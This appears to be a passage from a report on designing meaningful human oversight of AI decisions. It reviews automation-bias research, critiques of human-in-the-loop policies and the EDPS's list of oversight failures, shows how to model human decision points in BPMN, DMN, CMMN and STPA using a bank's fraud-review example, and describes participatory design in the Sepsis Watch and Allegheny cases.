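The flag itself affected what radiologists reported, separately from the evidence behind it. The software displayed a red triangle once its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw everything at once reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who judged first reported 25% and 40%. For findings that needed urgent care, whether they judged first made almost no difference.

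Judging first protected people from bad advice and also cost them some of the benefit of good advice. On the findings where experts agree most, accuracy was as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer shown at once | 96% | 62% |
| Radiologist judges first | 94% | 66% |

Compared with having people judge first, showing them the AI's answer at once raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when it was wrong. On these figures, the two orders would be equally accurate if the AI were wrong one time in three. Judging first is better if the AI is wrong more often than that, or if the errors people copy from it are much more harmful than those it helps them avoid. The one-in-three figure is only a rough guide, because the study was small and the differences were within its margin of error.

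The eight radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI as a second opinion. They changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first took no longer. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who did not judge first may have considered the AI's answers more carefully.

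Research on anchoring, the tendency for people's judgments to shift toward a number or answer they have already seen, suggests the same. *Bias by Necessity* (2026), a preprint, describes a study that recruited 312 people to make numerical estimates. A figure shown before the relevant information influenced their estimates more than one shown afterwards. However, the figures were not AI advice.

Whether the advice came before or after the radiologist's own decision made much less difference in a recent experiment on mammograms. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations while the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Human-AI Coevolution's *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, which appears to summarise the same experiment, reports automation bias in 36.1% of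 the manipulated cases and anchoring in 33.9%. The first figure covers advice given before the radiologist's decision, and the second seems to cover advice given after it. If so, these radiologists gave up correct judgments far more readily than those in Fogliato's study gave up any judgments, right or wrong. One study had six participants and the other had eight, so individual temperament could explain much of the difference.

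In most laboratory research on appropriate reliance on AI, people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts 20 studies in which people answered in several steps and four in which they saw the advice from the start. The stepwise design lets researchers see whether advice changed someone's mind, but its results may not carry over to workplaces where the AI's answer is already on the screen when the reviewer opens the case.

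The break-even point suggests a different order of steps for each of the bank's two agents. The screening agent is wrong about 41 of the 50 applicants it flags, so the investigator should judge the file before she sees the agent's reasons. The email agent is probably right about most fields, so the clerk may as well see the extracted data next to the form.

In the fraud review, an investigator who receives only flagged files knows before opening each one that the agent flagged it. The bank could prevent this without adding reviews by mixing the 50 flagged files with the 50 unflagged ones it already planned to sample, and hiding which ones were flagged until she has recorded her view.

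### When the AI finds nothing

AI can give wrong advice without making a visible claim that a reviewer could dispute. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience, to find out how incorrect AI suggestions affect them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment of this kind, in which the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

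False alarms did less damage. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that radiologists handled false positives well, but warns that they may be most likely to miss a cancer when the AI finds nothing. A flag gives the radiologist something specific to check, and without one she may conclude that she can stop looking.

Hiding the agent's result from the investigator makes checks more reliable for sampled unflagged files as well as for flagged cases. An investigator who sees "no fraud indicators found" may skim an unflagged file and confirm the agent's mistake, and the bank will then underestimate how many fraudsters the agent misses.

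### Showing evidence without a verdict

A designer can also change what the reviewer sees. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several versions of an AI assistant that helped people check facts, on examples where the AI was fairly unsure. When people saw the evidence the assistant had found but not its judgment, they were right 79.3% of the time on examples the AI would have got right, compared with 71.3% without the assistant. On examples the AI would have got wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. No other version raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong.

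*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people the AI's two most likely answers on 122 items where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The paper treats this difference as a sign of overreliance, but even where the AI was wrong, people did no worse with its answers than without them. A second method, in which people solved parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answer, avoided the uneven pattern but was 25.1 points less accurate than the first where the AI was right.

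The bank could apply the evidence-only approach to fraud review by showing the investigator the relevant passages of the money-laundering rules and the matching parts of the application, but not the agent's conclusion. The agent would still influence her through what it leaves out, so she would need the complete file as well.

### Ben Green's objection and the EDPS's list

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, draws on findings like these in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) to argue that many laws rely on people to perform a task that the evidence suggests they can't do. He also argues that the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to introduce a faulty or controversial algorithm. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the employee who approved the output rather than on whoever chose the system. The EDPS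 uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for such employees, because they take the blame that would otherwise damage the system's reputation.

The EDPS largely agrees, and warns that reliance on human operators as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems. Its report lists 12 assumptions that it considers mistaken, each with a case:

| Mistaken assumption | Case the EDPS cites |
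|---|---|
| The system will only meet conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions, such as heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgment | Wrong AI suggestions made 27 radiologists less accurate, whatever their experience |
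| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a score for the risk of reoffending |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the algorithm that set exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control system |
| Operators have the means to override | Polish employment advisers lacked time, training and clear rules |
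| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse treatments when simple explanations accompanied wrong advice |
| Oversight makes up for a system's flaws | Many oncologists lacked the time and tools to challenge IBM Watson's advice |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training in a score for partner violence |
| Operators are able to do the task | An Uber safety driver was watching a show when the car killed a pedestrian |
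| Operators have the right intentions | Managers of Australia's Robodebt scheme put volume ahead of accuracy |

The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate failure, so they show that each assumption can fail but not how often. Some are also very different from office work. The Uber driver had seconds to take over a moving car, while a fraud investigator has half an hour to review a file that doesn't change.

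The entry on explanations is the most open to dispute. In the mammography experiment with six radiologists, heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved both kinds of bias, to about 17%. Readers can check an explanation that points to a place on an image, but a short, plausible sentence about why a drug suits a patient may just persuade them. If that is the difference, the bank should prefer explanations that link to a passage in the customer's documents.

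### Replies to the objection

Defenders of human oversight can answer that most of these failures come from bad working conditions. The EDPS itself recommends better training, enough time and real authority, so it evidently thinks oversight can improve.

Some evidence supports **training**. The EDPS cites research in which people who had experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias. *Bias in the Loop* says that people who see a system's strengths before its weaknesses rely on it more and make more errors. The bank could therefore start its training with the agent's worst mistakes. General professional experience protects less dependably. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), more experienced pathologists relied less on an AI's estimates, but the paper warns that they may also ignore accurate advice.

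The same study supports giving reviewers more time, because time pressure strengthened the AI's influence on the pathologists' final judgments. An organisation that introduced AI to save time will find this the hardest recommendation to follow. At the bank, it means sending investigators fewer files.

The Polish case shows that **authority** is necessary, but the Joint Research Centre's professionals had complete authority and still passed on the software's bias. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Without this feedback, people who have the authority to change outcomes have no way to get better at it.

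These improvements do not fully answer Green's objection, because an agency could promise all of them without knowing whether its reviewers catch errors. He proposes requiring agencies to show, before they introduce an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit both claims to public review. The EDPS also calls for public evaluation and approval before deployment, and says that systems that violate fundamental rights should be banned rather than supervised.

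This seems the strongest reply, because it replaces a dispute about human nature with a measurement that each organisation can make. The mammography trials show that such tests are possible on a large scale. They don't refute Green, who is mainly concerned with flawed systems in government, because the AI in those trials was already good at its task.

A bank can run a much smaller test by planting errors. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tells the screener at once whether she found them. Suppose the bank hides 50 outputs it knows to be wrong among ordinary cases, and its reviewers correct 35. The measured catch rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. If an error costs 2,000 euros and a review costs 20, the routing threshold is then between about 1.2%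 and 1.8%. That range is narrow enough to be useful, and a test of this size would clearly distinguish a catch rate of 20% from one of 70%.

The planted errors should be rare. The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when failures seldom occur, so reviewers who see an error in every fifth file during the test will probably catch a larger share of errors than they would at work, where only one file in a hundred might contain one. The planted errors should also include cases in which the agent wrongly reports nothing, since experienced readers missed those errors most.

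Investigators who catch planted errors before launch may not keep catching them afterward. In the PRAIM study, radiologists switched between programs depending on the AI's tag. The researchers had not expected this and learned about it only from feedback sessions while the study was running. The bank's investigators will find shortcuts of their own, so the bank should keep planting a few errors each month after the agents go live.

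## Drawing human decisions in a process diagram

The bank has chosen its decision points, set a threshold and settled what its investigators should see first. It now has to write this down so that programmers can build it and investigators can check it. Many organisations do this with a diagram in BPMN, a standard maintained by the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium. OMG's *Business Process Model and Notation* (2014), the web page for version 2.0.2, describes a flowchart-like notation for people who design and manage processes that is also precise enough to translate into software. If software runs the diagram, a misplaced arrow can cause it to open an account by mistake.

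### The symbols

A reader can follow a BPMN diagram by imagining a token that stands for one applicant's case and moves along the arrows. Each participant, such as the bank or the customer, has a large box called a pool that contains everything it does. Lanes divide the pool into bands, and in this example each lane belongs to one role or one system. Solid arrows show the order of steps inside a pool, and dashed arrows show messages between pools.

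| Symbol | Appearance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Service task | Rounded box with gears | Software does the work |
| Business rule task | Rounded box with a small table | Software applies a set of rules and returns the result |
| User task | Rounded box with a human figure | A person does the work with the help of software |
| Manual task | Rounded box with a hand | A person does the work without software |
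| Exclusive gateway | Diamond, empty or with an X | The case leaves along exactly one arrow |
| Parallel gateway | Diamond with a plus sign | The flow splits into simultaneous paths, or waits for all of them |
| Timer event | Circle with a clock | Something happens at a set time or after a set delay |
| Escalation event | Circle with an upward arrowhead | One part of the process alerts a higher level |
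| Data object | Page with a folded corner | Information that a step uses or produces |

User tasks and manual tasks both involve people, but only a user task can reliably pause a case until a person acts. According to OMG's *Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN)* (2011), the version 2.0 specification, the software that runs the process manages user tasks but doesn't track when a manual task starts or finishes. The software therefore can't wait for a manual task to finish. If software runs the process, the designer should draw a human decision point as a user task.

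Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) has no symbol for an approval. OMG's issue list for BPMN includes a complaint about this in version 1.1, marked as resolved in version 1.2, but version 2.0 still has no approval task type. A user task may involve approving something, reviewing it or typing an address, and the reader can tell which only from the task's label.

### The rule that sends a case to a person

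BPMN shows where the software applies a rule but not what the rule is. OMG has a companion standard, DMN, for describing the rule. Its current version, 1.5, dates from August 2024 (OMG, *Decision Model and Notation*, 2024). One kind of DMN diagram shows what a decision depends on, such as an applicant's data, the result of an earlier decision or a regulation. The rule itself is often written as a decision table.

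DMN can describe people's decisions as well as automated ones. For a process that mixes the two, OMG suggests user tasks for people's decisions and business rule tasks for the software's. If a rule refers some cases to a reviewer, the designer has to specify the rule completely but can leave the reviewer's reasoning open. The term "decision point" can confuse readers, because DMN's glossary uses it for a step where software decides, which a designer models with a business rule task.

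Suppose the screening agent gives each applicant a fraud score from 0 to 100, and the bank's cost calculation puts the routing threshold at 60. The bank also wants investigators to check a random sample of 50 low-scoring files without knowing which files those are. This decision table covers both:

| U | Fraud score | In the random sample? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing | Any | Investigator |
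| 2 | 60 or more | Any | Investigator |
| 3 | Below 60 | Yes | Investigator |
| 4 | Below 60 | No | Activate account |

The U in the corner is the hit policy, which specifies what happens when several rules match the same case. According to *DMN Hit Policy*, documentation from the process software maker Camunda, the table shows the policy by its first letter, and the default is U, for "unique". This means no two rules may match the same case. Under F, for "first", the software uses the first matching rule, so the order of the rows matters. If a designer chose F, moved rule 4 to the top and changed its "No" to "Any", every low-scoring applicant would get an account and the sample would be empty, though nothing would look broken.

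A table can also have gaps. If rule 2 said "more than 60", a score of exactly 60 would match no rule. Without rule 1, an application would also match no rule if the agent timed out and returned no score. A designer who thinks only about good and bad scores will easily forget that case.

### The fraud review, symbol by symbol

The bank's pool has four lanes, for the screening agent, the onboarding software, the fraud investigators and their manager. The customer and the external investigators have their own pools. The fraud part of the diagram starts once the customer has passed the credit check:

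1. In the agent's lane, a service task called "Score application" reads the data object "Application" and produces another, "Fraud assessment", which contains the score and the relevant passages of the money-laundering rules.
2. In the software's lane, a business rule task called "Determine route" applies the decision table.
3. An exclusive gateway sends the case along one of two arrows, to step 4 for review or straight to step 8.
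4. In the investigators' lane, a user task called "Decide on applicant" receives the application, the guidebooks and the fraud assessment.
5. A timer on the edge of that task goes off after two working days. It takes the case away from the first investigator and sends it to an identical user task for the other one.
6. A timer on the second task also goes off after two working days, but it leaves the task open. It leads to an escalation event that alerts the manager, who has to find someone to decide.
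7. Once an investigator has decided, an exclusive gateway offers three arrows. "Grant" leads to step 8. "Refer" sends the file to the external investigators and leaves the account closed. "Ask" requests a missing document from the customer, then returns the case to the investigator when the document arrives or after a week without it.
8. In the software's lane, a service task called "Activate account" opens the account. The only arrows that lead to it are the direct one from step 3 and "Grant" from step 7.

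A reader can check whether step 4 is a human decision point by starting at "Activate account" and following the arrows backwards. One path leads through an investigator's decision, while the other leads straight back to the decision table. In the running example, 900 of every 1,000 applicants take the second path. The remaining 100 are the 50 flagged applicants and the 50 in the sample, whose accounts also have to wait so that the investigators can't tell which files the agent flagged.

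The two timers look almost the same, but a solid outline means the timer interrupts the task, and a dashed outline means the task continues. If the designer gave the first timer a dashed outline, both investigators would have the same file open. One could grant access while the other referred the customer, and the software would carry out both decisions.

The escalation needs one more symbol because a higher level of the process has to catch it. The bank would put steps 4 to 6 inside a subprocess, a box that groups several steps, and attach the escalation event to the edge of the box.

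### Drawing errors and what they do

A BPMN gateway only routes the case, using existing data or the result of an earlier task. It's easy to mistake for a decision because it's drawn as a diamond, which stands for a decision in an ordinary flowchart. Suppose the designer leaves out the user task and draws a diamond labelled "Fraud?" in the investigators' lane. The programmer needs data to determine which arrow the case follows, and the only data available is the agent's score. The finished software therefore routes the case by that score, although the diagram appears to show an investigator deciding.

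Leaving out a gateway can be just as bad. A designer might draw two plain arrows from "Decide on applicant", label them "Grant" and "Refer", and assume the software will follow the right one. But in BPMN, several unconditional arrows out of a task start parallel paths, so the software would open the account and refer the applicant to the external investigators at the same time.

Arrows *into* a task can cause a similar mistake. Suppose the bank wants to save time by running the credit check and the fraud review at the same time, and draws an arrow from each to "Activate account". Under OMG's rules, a task with several incoming arrows starts whenever a case arrives along any one of them, without waiting for the others. The credit check takes seconds, so the account opens while the fraud file is still in the queue. If the investigator grants access two days later, the software activates the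 account again. A parallel gateway before the task would make the software wait for both results.

**Placing the review after the effect** is the error in Jalali's original process. Every symbol in such a diagram can be correct, so the reader has to notice that "Activate account" is to the left of the human figure.

Without the timeout, a case waits until someone opens it. This is safe against fraud, but an honest customer may wait for weeks because an investigator is ill. Staff tired of angry phone calls may then start opening accounts in ways that no diagram shows.

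**Letting silence count as approval** takes only one arrow, from the timer to "Activate account", and moves the process from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A fraudster could exploit this by applying just before a public holiday, when the timer may run out before anyone reviews the application. Designers can make the same mistake less visibly with a default arrow, which a gateway uses when no other condition is true. If the default arrow leads to "Activate account", the process activates the account without human approval whenever the decision table returns no result.

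When a reviewer has **no way to reject or correct**, the diagram usually shows a user task with one outgoing arrow. However long an investigator spends reading the file, she can only press "complete" in the software. To let her correct the agent's extracted data as well as reject the applicant, the designer also needs an arrow that takes the corrected data back to step 1, because the old score was based on the wrong data.

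**An AI agent is easily hidden in a person's lane** when a bank updates an old diagram. The agent now does the investigators' old task, "Assess fraud risk", but the box is still in their lane. An auditor who counts human figures will then report a human assessment for all 1,000 applicants. Moving the box to its own lane helps, but *Towards Modeling Human-Agentic Collaborative Workflows* (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, 2024) points out that standard BPMN can't mark a lane as belonging to an AI agent, and can show how reliable an agent's output is only in a text annotation. The designer can only give the lane a clear name. The paper proposes an extension with symbols for both the agent's lane and its reliability.

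Even when a diagram is correct, the software may behave differently. When Jalali's students rebuilt their BPMN designs in the workflow tool n8n, they had to document workarounds for whatever the tool couldn't do as drawn. The bank should therefore test the finished software with a few awkward cases, such as a missing score or an investigator who never answers.

### The six attributes in the notation

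BPMN covers the six attributes of a decision point unevenly:

| Attribute | What a symbol shows | What needs a note or a setting | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | The label of the user task | The criteria | Whether the investigator applies them |
| Who decides | The lane | Required training and authority | Whether she can really say no |
| Information | Data objects with arrows to the task | What appears first on the screen | Whether she reads it |
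| Options | The gateway after the task | Any reasons she must give | Whether her manager discourages one of them |
| Deadline | The timer | How the bank counts working days | How much time she has for each file |
| No answer | The arrow from the timer | Who covers for absences | Whether that person has time |

The designer can show more about the **information** used in a decision than most diagrams do. If the bank wants the investigator to judge a file before she sees the agent's reasons, it can draw two user tasks in a row, "Record own view" and "Decide on applicant", with an arrow from the fraud assessment only to the second. If the bank links its BPMN and DMN models, software can check that an earlier step supplies all the data a decision needs.

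In BPMN, the designer can specify **who decides** by naming a person, a group, a role or an organisation, or by having the software look up the right person for each case. OMG's specification treats a failed lookup as if it had returned nobody. If the rule is "the investigator on duty" and the duty roster is empty on a Sunday, the software assigns the case to no one, although the diagram still shows a human figure. Someone then notices the case only when the timer goes off.

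A process diagram has no symbol for how much time people have to decide or whether they have real authority. Suppose 80 files arrive on the same morning. Two investigators who each work seven hours a day have 28 hours between them before the first timers go off. That allows 21 minutes per file, but a careful review takes 30. The diagram would look the same if only eight files had arrived, so the bank has to simulate the process to find an overloaded queue, as Jalali's students did. Similarly, a diagram of the Polish employment service could have shown an override path in every office, including those where managers had forbidden its use.

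The designer can put such facts in a text annotation, for example "30 minutes per file, at most 28 files a day for the team", which an investigator can cite when 80 files arrive. But the software ignores annotations, and Ait and colleagues warn that describing behaviour in ordinary language invites misinterpretation. A limit that matters should also appear as a rule the software enforces.

### How well people understand process diagrams

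*A Study into the Factors that Influence the Understandability of Business Process Models* (Reijers and Mendling, 2011) used a questionnaire to test how well students from three universities understood realistic process models. The reader's background and the model's features both affected understanding, and background seemed to matter more. This is awkward for the bank because the person who draws the diagram usually knows the notation much better than the investigators who have to check it.

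Mendling, Reijers and van der Aalst (2010) turned earlier research into practical advice in *Seven Process Modeling Guidelines*. Their recommendations include using as few elements as possible, labelling tasks with a verb and an object, and splitting up models with more than 50 elements. They also advise against inclusive gateways, which can send a case along one arrow or several.

The advice to use few elements conflicts with the need to draw timers, escalations and rejection paths. The bank could draw two diagrams, an overview that shows the whole fraud review as one box and a detailed diagram of what happens inside it. The overview should still show that "Activate account" comes after the box, since that is what most readers need to know.

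Some patterns are hard even for people with training. Master's students in Jalali's course had to show that a customer can withdraw until the external investigation comes back positive. To do this, they had to draw a region in which a withdrawal cancels all the work under way. They found this demanding, and Jalali plans to teach it later in the course. Ait and colleagues suspect that the extra loops needed to show an agent checking its own work also make a diagram harder to read, though they did not test this.

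None of this research shows how often readers notice a missing timeout or a review in the wrong place. The bank can find out easily by asking investigators questions with a definite answer, such as "What happens to this customer if nobody opens the file by Thursday?" If half of them get it wrong, the diagram should be revised, even if it follows every rule of the notation.

A language model asked to check the diagram may miss some of these errors. Jalali describes an experiment by Kluza and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Flash questions about five BPMN diagrams and had them look for errors in 30 flawed ones. According to Jalali, the experiment showed limits in the models' reasoning about the order of steps, which is needed to find most of the errors above. Both models are now old, so newer ones may do better, but the bank would have to test them on diagrams with known errors.

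### When the order of steps isn't fixed

BPMN suits the fraud review because every file follows roughly the same path. It suits the external investigation less well because what the investigator finds determines what she does next. She might phone an employer, examine a passport or compare the file with an old case, and a BPMN diagram showing every possible order would be unreadable.

OMG's Case Management Model and Notation (CMMN) is for work of this kind. OMG's *Common Meta-model and Notation for Modeling* contrasts it with traditional processes, which follow predefined sequences of activities. A CMMN diagram shows the tasks, the conditions under which they become available and the milestones the case should reach. Some tasks are discretionary, so the investigator can add them to the plan while she works on the case.

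Human decision points look different in CMMN. OMG's *Case Management Model and Notation* (version 1.1) has separate symbols for blocking and non-blocking human tasks. The case waits for a person to finish a blocking task, but a non-blocking task counts as complete as soon as it starts, so only a blocking task can be a human decision point. The bank could draw "Confirm fraud" as a required blocking task that comes before any report to the police and leave everything before it to the investigator's judgment.

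CMMN gives experts more freedom, but that makes it harder to check that they did enough. If every inquiry is discretionary, an investigator can confirm fraud without making any. The bank should make at least one or two inquiries compulsory.

### Flowcharts and control diagrams

A plain flowchart of the fraud review would have boxes for "AI scores application" and "Activate account", with a diamond for "Suspicious?" between them. It takes a few minutes to draw and nearly everyone will understand it, so it is useful for a first discussion. But it doesn't show who decides whether an application is suspicious, or what happens if nobody does. A designer can add this information with notes or lanes, but a flowchart that needs many such additions might as well be drawn in BPMN.

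System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in complex systems, uses a diagram that shows who controls what but not the order of steps (Leveson and Thomas, *STPA Handbook*, 2018). Each controller, which can be a person or a machine, sits above the thing it controls. Downward arrows stand for control actions and upward arrows for feedback.

In the bank's control diagram, the investigator sits above the onboarding software. Her control actions are to grant access, refer the customer or ask for a document, and she receives the file as feedback. The screening agent also sits above the software, because its score alone is enough to open an account for most applicants. The manager sits above the investigators, and her control actions include setting targets and assigning staff.

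The analyst then asks of each control action how it could be unsafe. For "grant access", the four standard questions might produce these answers:

- **The investigator doesn't provide it when it's needed.** An honest customer has no account.
- **She provides it when it's unsafe.** A fraudster gets an account.
- **She provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.** She grants access before the missing document arrives.
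- **It stops too soon or lasts too long.** The customer keeps full access after new evidence of fraud comes in.

The fourth answer shows a gap in the BPMN diagram, which ends when the account opens and has no step for removing access.

The diagram also has no feedback arrow from later fraud losses to the investigators, so they never find out which of the customers they cleared turned out to be criminals. This gap is easy to overlook in BPMN because each diagram follows one case from start to finish, and the feedback would arrive months after the case closes.

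| Question about the fraud review | Flowchart | BPMN | CMMN | STPA control diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In what order do the steps happen? | Yes | Yes | Only where one depends on another | No |
| Who decides? | Only in the text | Lane and user task | Human task and its assigned role | Controller |
| What happens without an answer? | Only if someone adds it | Timer | Timer | The analyst has to ask |
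| Do investigators learn from results? | No | Only with a separate process | Only with a separate task | Feedback arrow |
| Who can put pressure on them? | No | No | No | Higher controllers |

BPMN should be this bank's main diagram because it shows whether the account opens before or after the decision, and much depends on that order. A control diagram is also worth a day's work before the programmers start, because it covers pressure and feedback, which BPMN leaves out.

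## How the people affected change the diagram

So far, the bank's diagram contains only what its designers know, and they may never have reviewed a fraud file or waited weeks for an account. Herrmann (2026) points out in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that everyday work follows management's rules only in part, because groups develop their own conventions. If the designers don't ask about those conventions, staff will probably adapt the process after launch, and the diagram will no longer be accurate.

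### What each group knows

The fraud investigators know which documents are usually missing and what they do when the official procedure doesn't fit. The process owner, the manager responsible for onboarding from start to finish, knows the targets and can move staff between steps. Engineers know how the software fails. Legal and risk staff know, for example, that money-laundering law forbids the bank from tipping off a customer it is reporting, so a friendly message explaining a delay could be illegal.

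The people the bank decides about know things about their own lives that no database contains. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the consultation draft that preceded the Dutch authority's final guidance, gives the example of an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. An algorithm may draw the wrong conclusion from the empty field, and someone who has had this problem could warn the bank before it writes the rule.

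The Dutch draft recommends that the people who carry out human intervention, whom it calls "assessors", help design both the process and the algorithm. Managers and developers may be too far from the work to have the necessary expertise.

### From watching the work to a trial run

The bank can start by having someone sit with an investigator for a few days, write down everything she does with each file, including phone calls and private notes, and ask her about it afterwards. Elish (2018) based a study of a hospital's AI tool on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation, and a bank could easily spare that much time.

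In a **mapping workshop**, the people who perform the steps map the process together. The facilitator puts a card saying "Account open" on the wall, asks what must happen immediately before it, and works backwards to the application. Each card names a role and the information that role needs. If two people describe a step differently, the facilitator keeps both cards, because both may be right. Investigators should put up their cards before their manager does, or they may repeat the manager's version.

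A **walk-through** tests the draft diagram on closed cases. Participants put a coin on the start symbol and move it one step at a time, saying who acts and what that person sees. They have found a problem if the coin gets stuck or someone says, "We'd never do that." The bank should ask investigators for the most awkward cases they remember, because random selection can easily miss unusual ones. If 2% of applicants act through a legal guardian, for example, 20 randomly chosen cases have only a 33% chance of including one.

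In a **trial run**, reviewers use the working software before it affects anyone. The Dutch draft suggests finding out how much time assessors need, what knowledge they lack and which variables they think the algorithm is missing. It adds that the organisation may need synthetic data for this. If the bank's investigators turn out to need 45 minutes per file instead of 30, their capacity falls from 28 files a day to 18, and the bank can change the routing threshold before customers start waiting.

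### Sepsis Watch: who receives the alert and who decides

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina used all of these methods in some form when it built Sepsis Watch. Sepsis, a reaction to infection, can kill quickly. The hospital's earlier warning software had failed because it overwhelmed staff. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the software displayed more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications.

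Front-line clinicians proposed a new attempt in 2015, and their views changed the software's purpose. They believed that most treatment failures happened because staff didn't follow up, rather than because they missed the sepsis. The team therefore built software that predicts risk and also tracks each patient's treatment over the following hours.

Clinicians also proposed sending the alerts to rapid response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, instead of to the busy emergency department. The nurse checks a tablet and phones the emergency physician about every patient who is at high risk of sepsis or already meets the criteria for it. The nurse is not allowed to diagnose or treat anyone. The physician decides whether to treat, and the nurse can move the patient to the treatment list only after speaking with the physician.

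The alert therefore belongs in the nurse's lane and the human decision point in the physician's. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) includes a diagram of this kind. At a second hospital, described in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses decide whether to tell a physician, and they pass on about 55% of the alerts. The note "a nurse receives the alert" would be accurate for both hospitals, but only nurses at the second can decide not to pass an alert on.

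The nurses' capacity helped determine the threshold at Duke. The team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. Only about one high-risk alert in five was correct, which was tolerable because a false alarm required a phone call and a physician's judgment. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and about 7 more were at high risk.

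For three months, the software ran on live data without guiding care, while a few clinicians tested it. Nurses then practised on invented patients. An early version of the application had let users "snooze" a patient, which hid the patient from the screen for 12 hours. The next version kept every patient visible.

Sepsis Watch went live in November 2018, and staff soon changed the workflow again. The rapid response nurse had been phoning a charge nurse, who managed arrivals and was supposed to pass the message to the bedside nurse. The team had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly instead. Nurses had also started using a paper form alongside the tablet. The developers treated the form as a sign of what the application lacked, and a January 2019 update allowed longer comments and showed which treatments a physician had ordered. A committee of nursing, medical and administrative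 leaders approved the changes.

Participation was uneven, though. Two rapid response nurses helped design the system, but many emergency physicians didn't know about it in the first few weeks. According to the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, some physicians reacted to the nurses' calls with indifference or suspicion. Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, had no good answer when physicians asked why the AI had flagged a patient. Clinical leaders had agreed to give up explanations for better predictions, but the nurses had to make the phone calls. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins use the term "repair" for the extra work of making such a system fit existing relationships. Sendak and colleagues list no patients among the team's members.

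Duke extended Sepsis Watch to two community hospitals in June 2019, and a later study tested its model on records from four emergency departments at another health system, Summa Health. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* mentions that study and says that Sepsis Watch improved treatment at Duke, but the figures it gives for the improvement are Duke's results from before the launch. Sendak and colleagues report no clinical outcomes, so their paper is good evidence that clinicians can reshape a workflow, but not that patients did better as a result.

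### The Allegheny tool: overrides and unanswered requests

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016 at its hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. The tool uses county records to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years, and displays a score from 1 to 20. A call screener considers the score and what the caller said, then recommends whether to investigate. The highest scores triggered a "mandatory" investigation, but a supervisor could override it.

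The override affected decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined decisions made while a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) calculated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children, compared with the 9% gap that resulted from the workers' decisions.

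These results are more encouraging than those of the Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which professionals reproduced their software's bias. One likely reason is that call screeners had information the software lacked, including the call itself. But the county never let the algorithm decide alone, so the comparison with it is hypothetical. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the individual decisions were right.

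Researchers also asked the workers what they would change. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) found that screeners wanted to know whether a child was in danger now, while the tool's score was about the next two years. In *"Why Do I Care What's Similar?"* (2022), 12 social workers responded to possible new designs for the tool. They wanted to understand the score and add what they knew about the family. Some also objected to judging a family by what had happened to similar ones.

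In *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) held seven workshops with 35 people who had been through child welfare systems or worked in them. Participants worried that predictive tools made existing problems worse, and suggested alternatives that used little or no technology. On a process diagram, the social workers' request would add an arrow carrying their own information into the assessment, while some workshop participants' suggestions would remove the scoring task.

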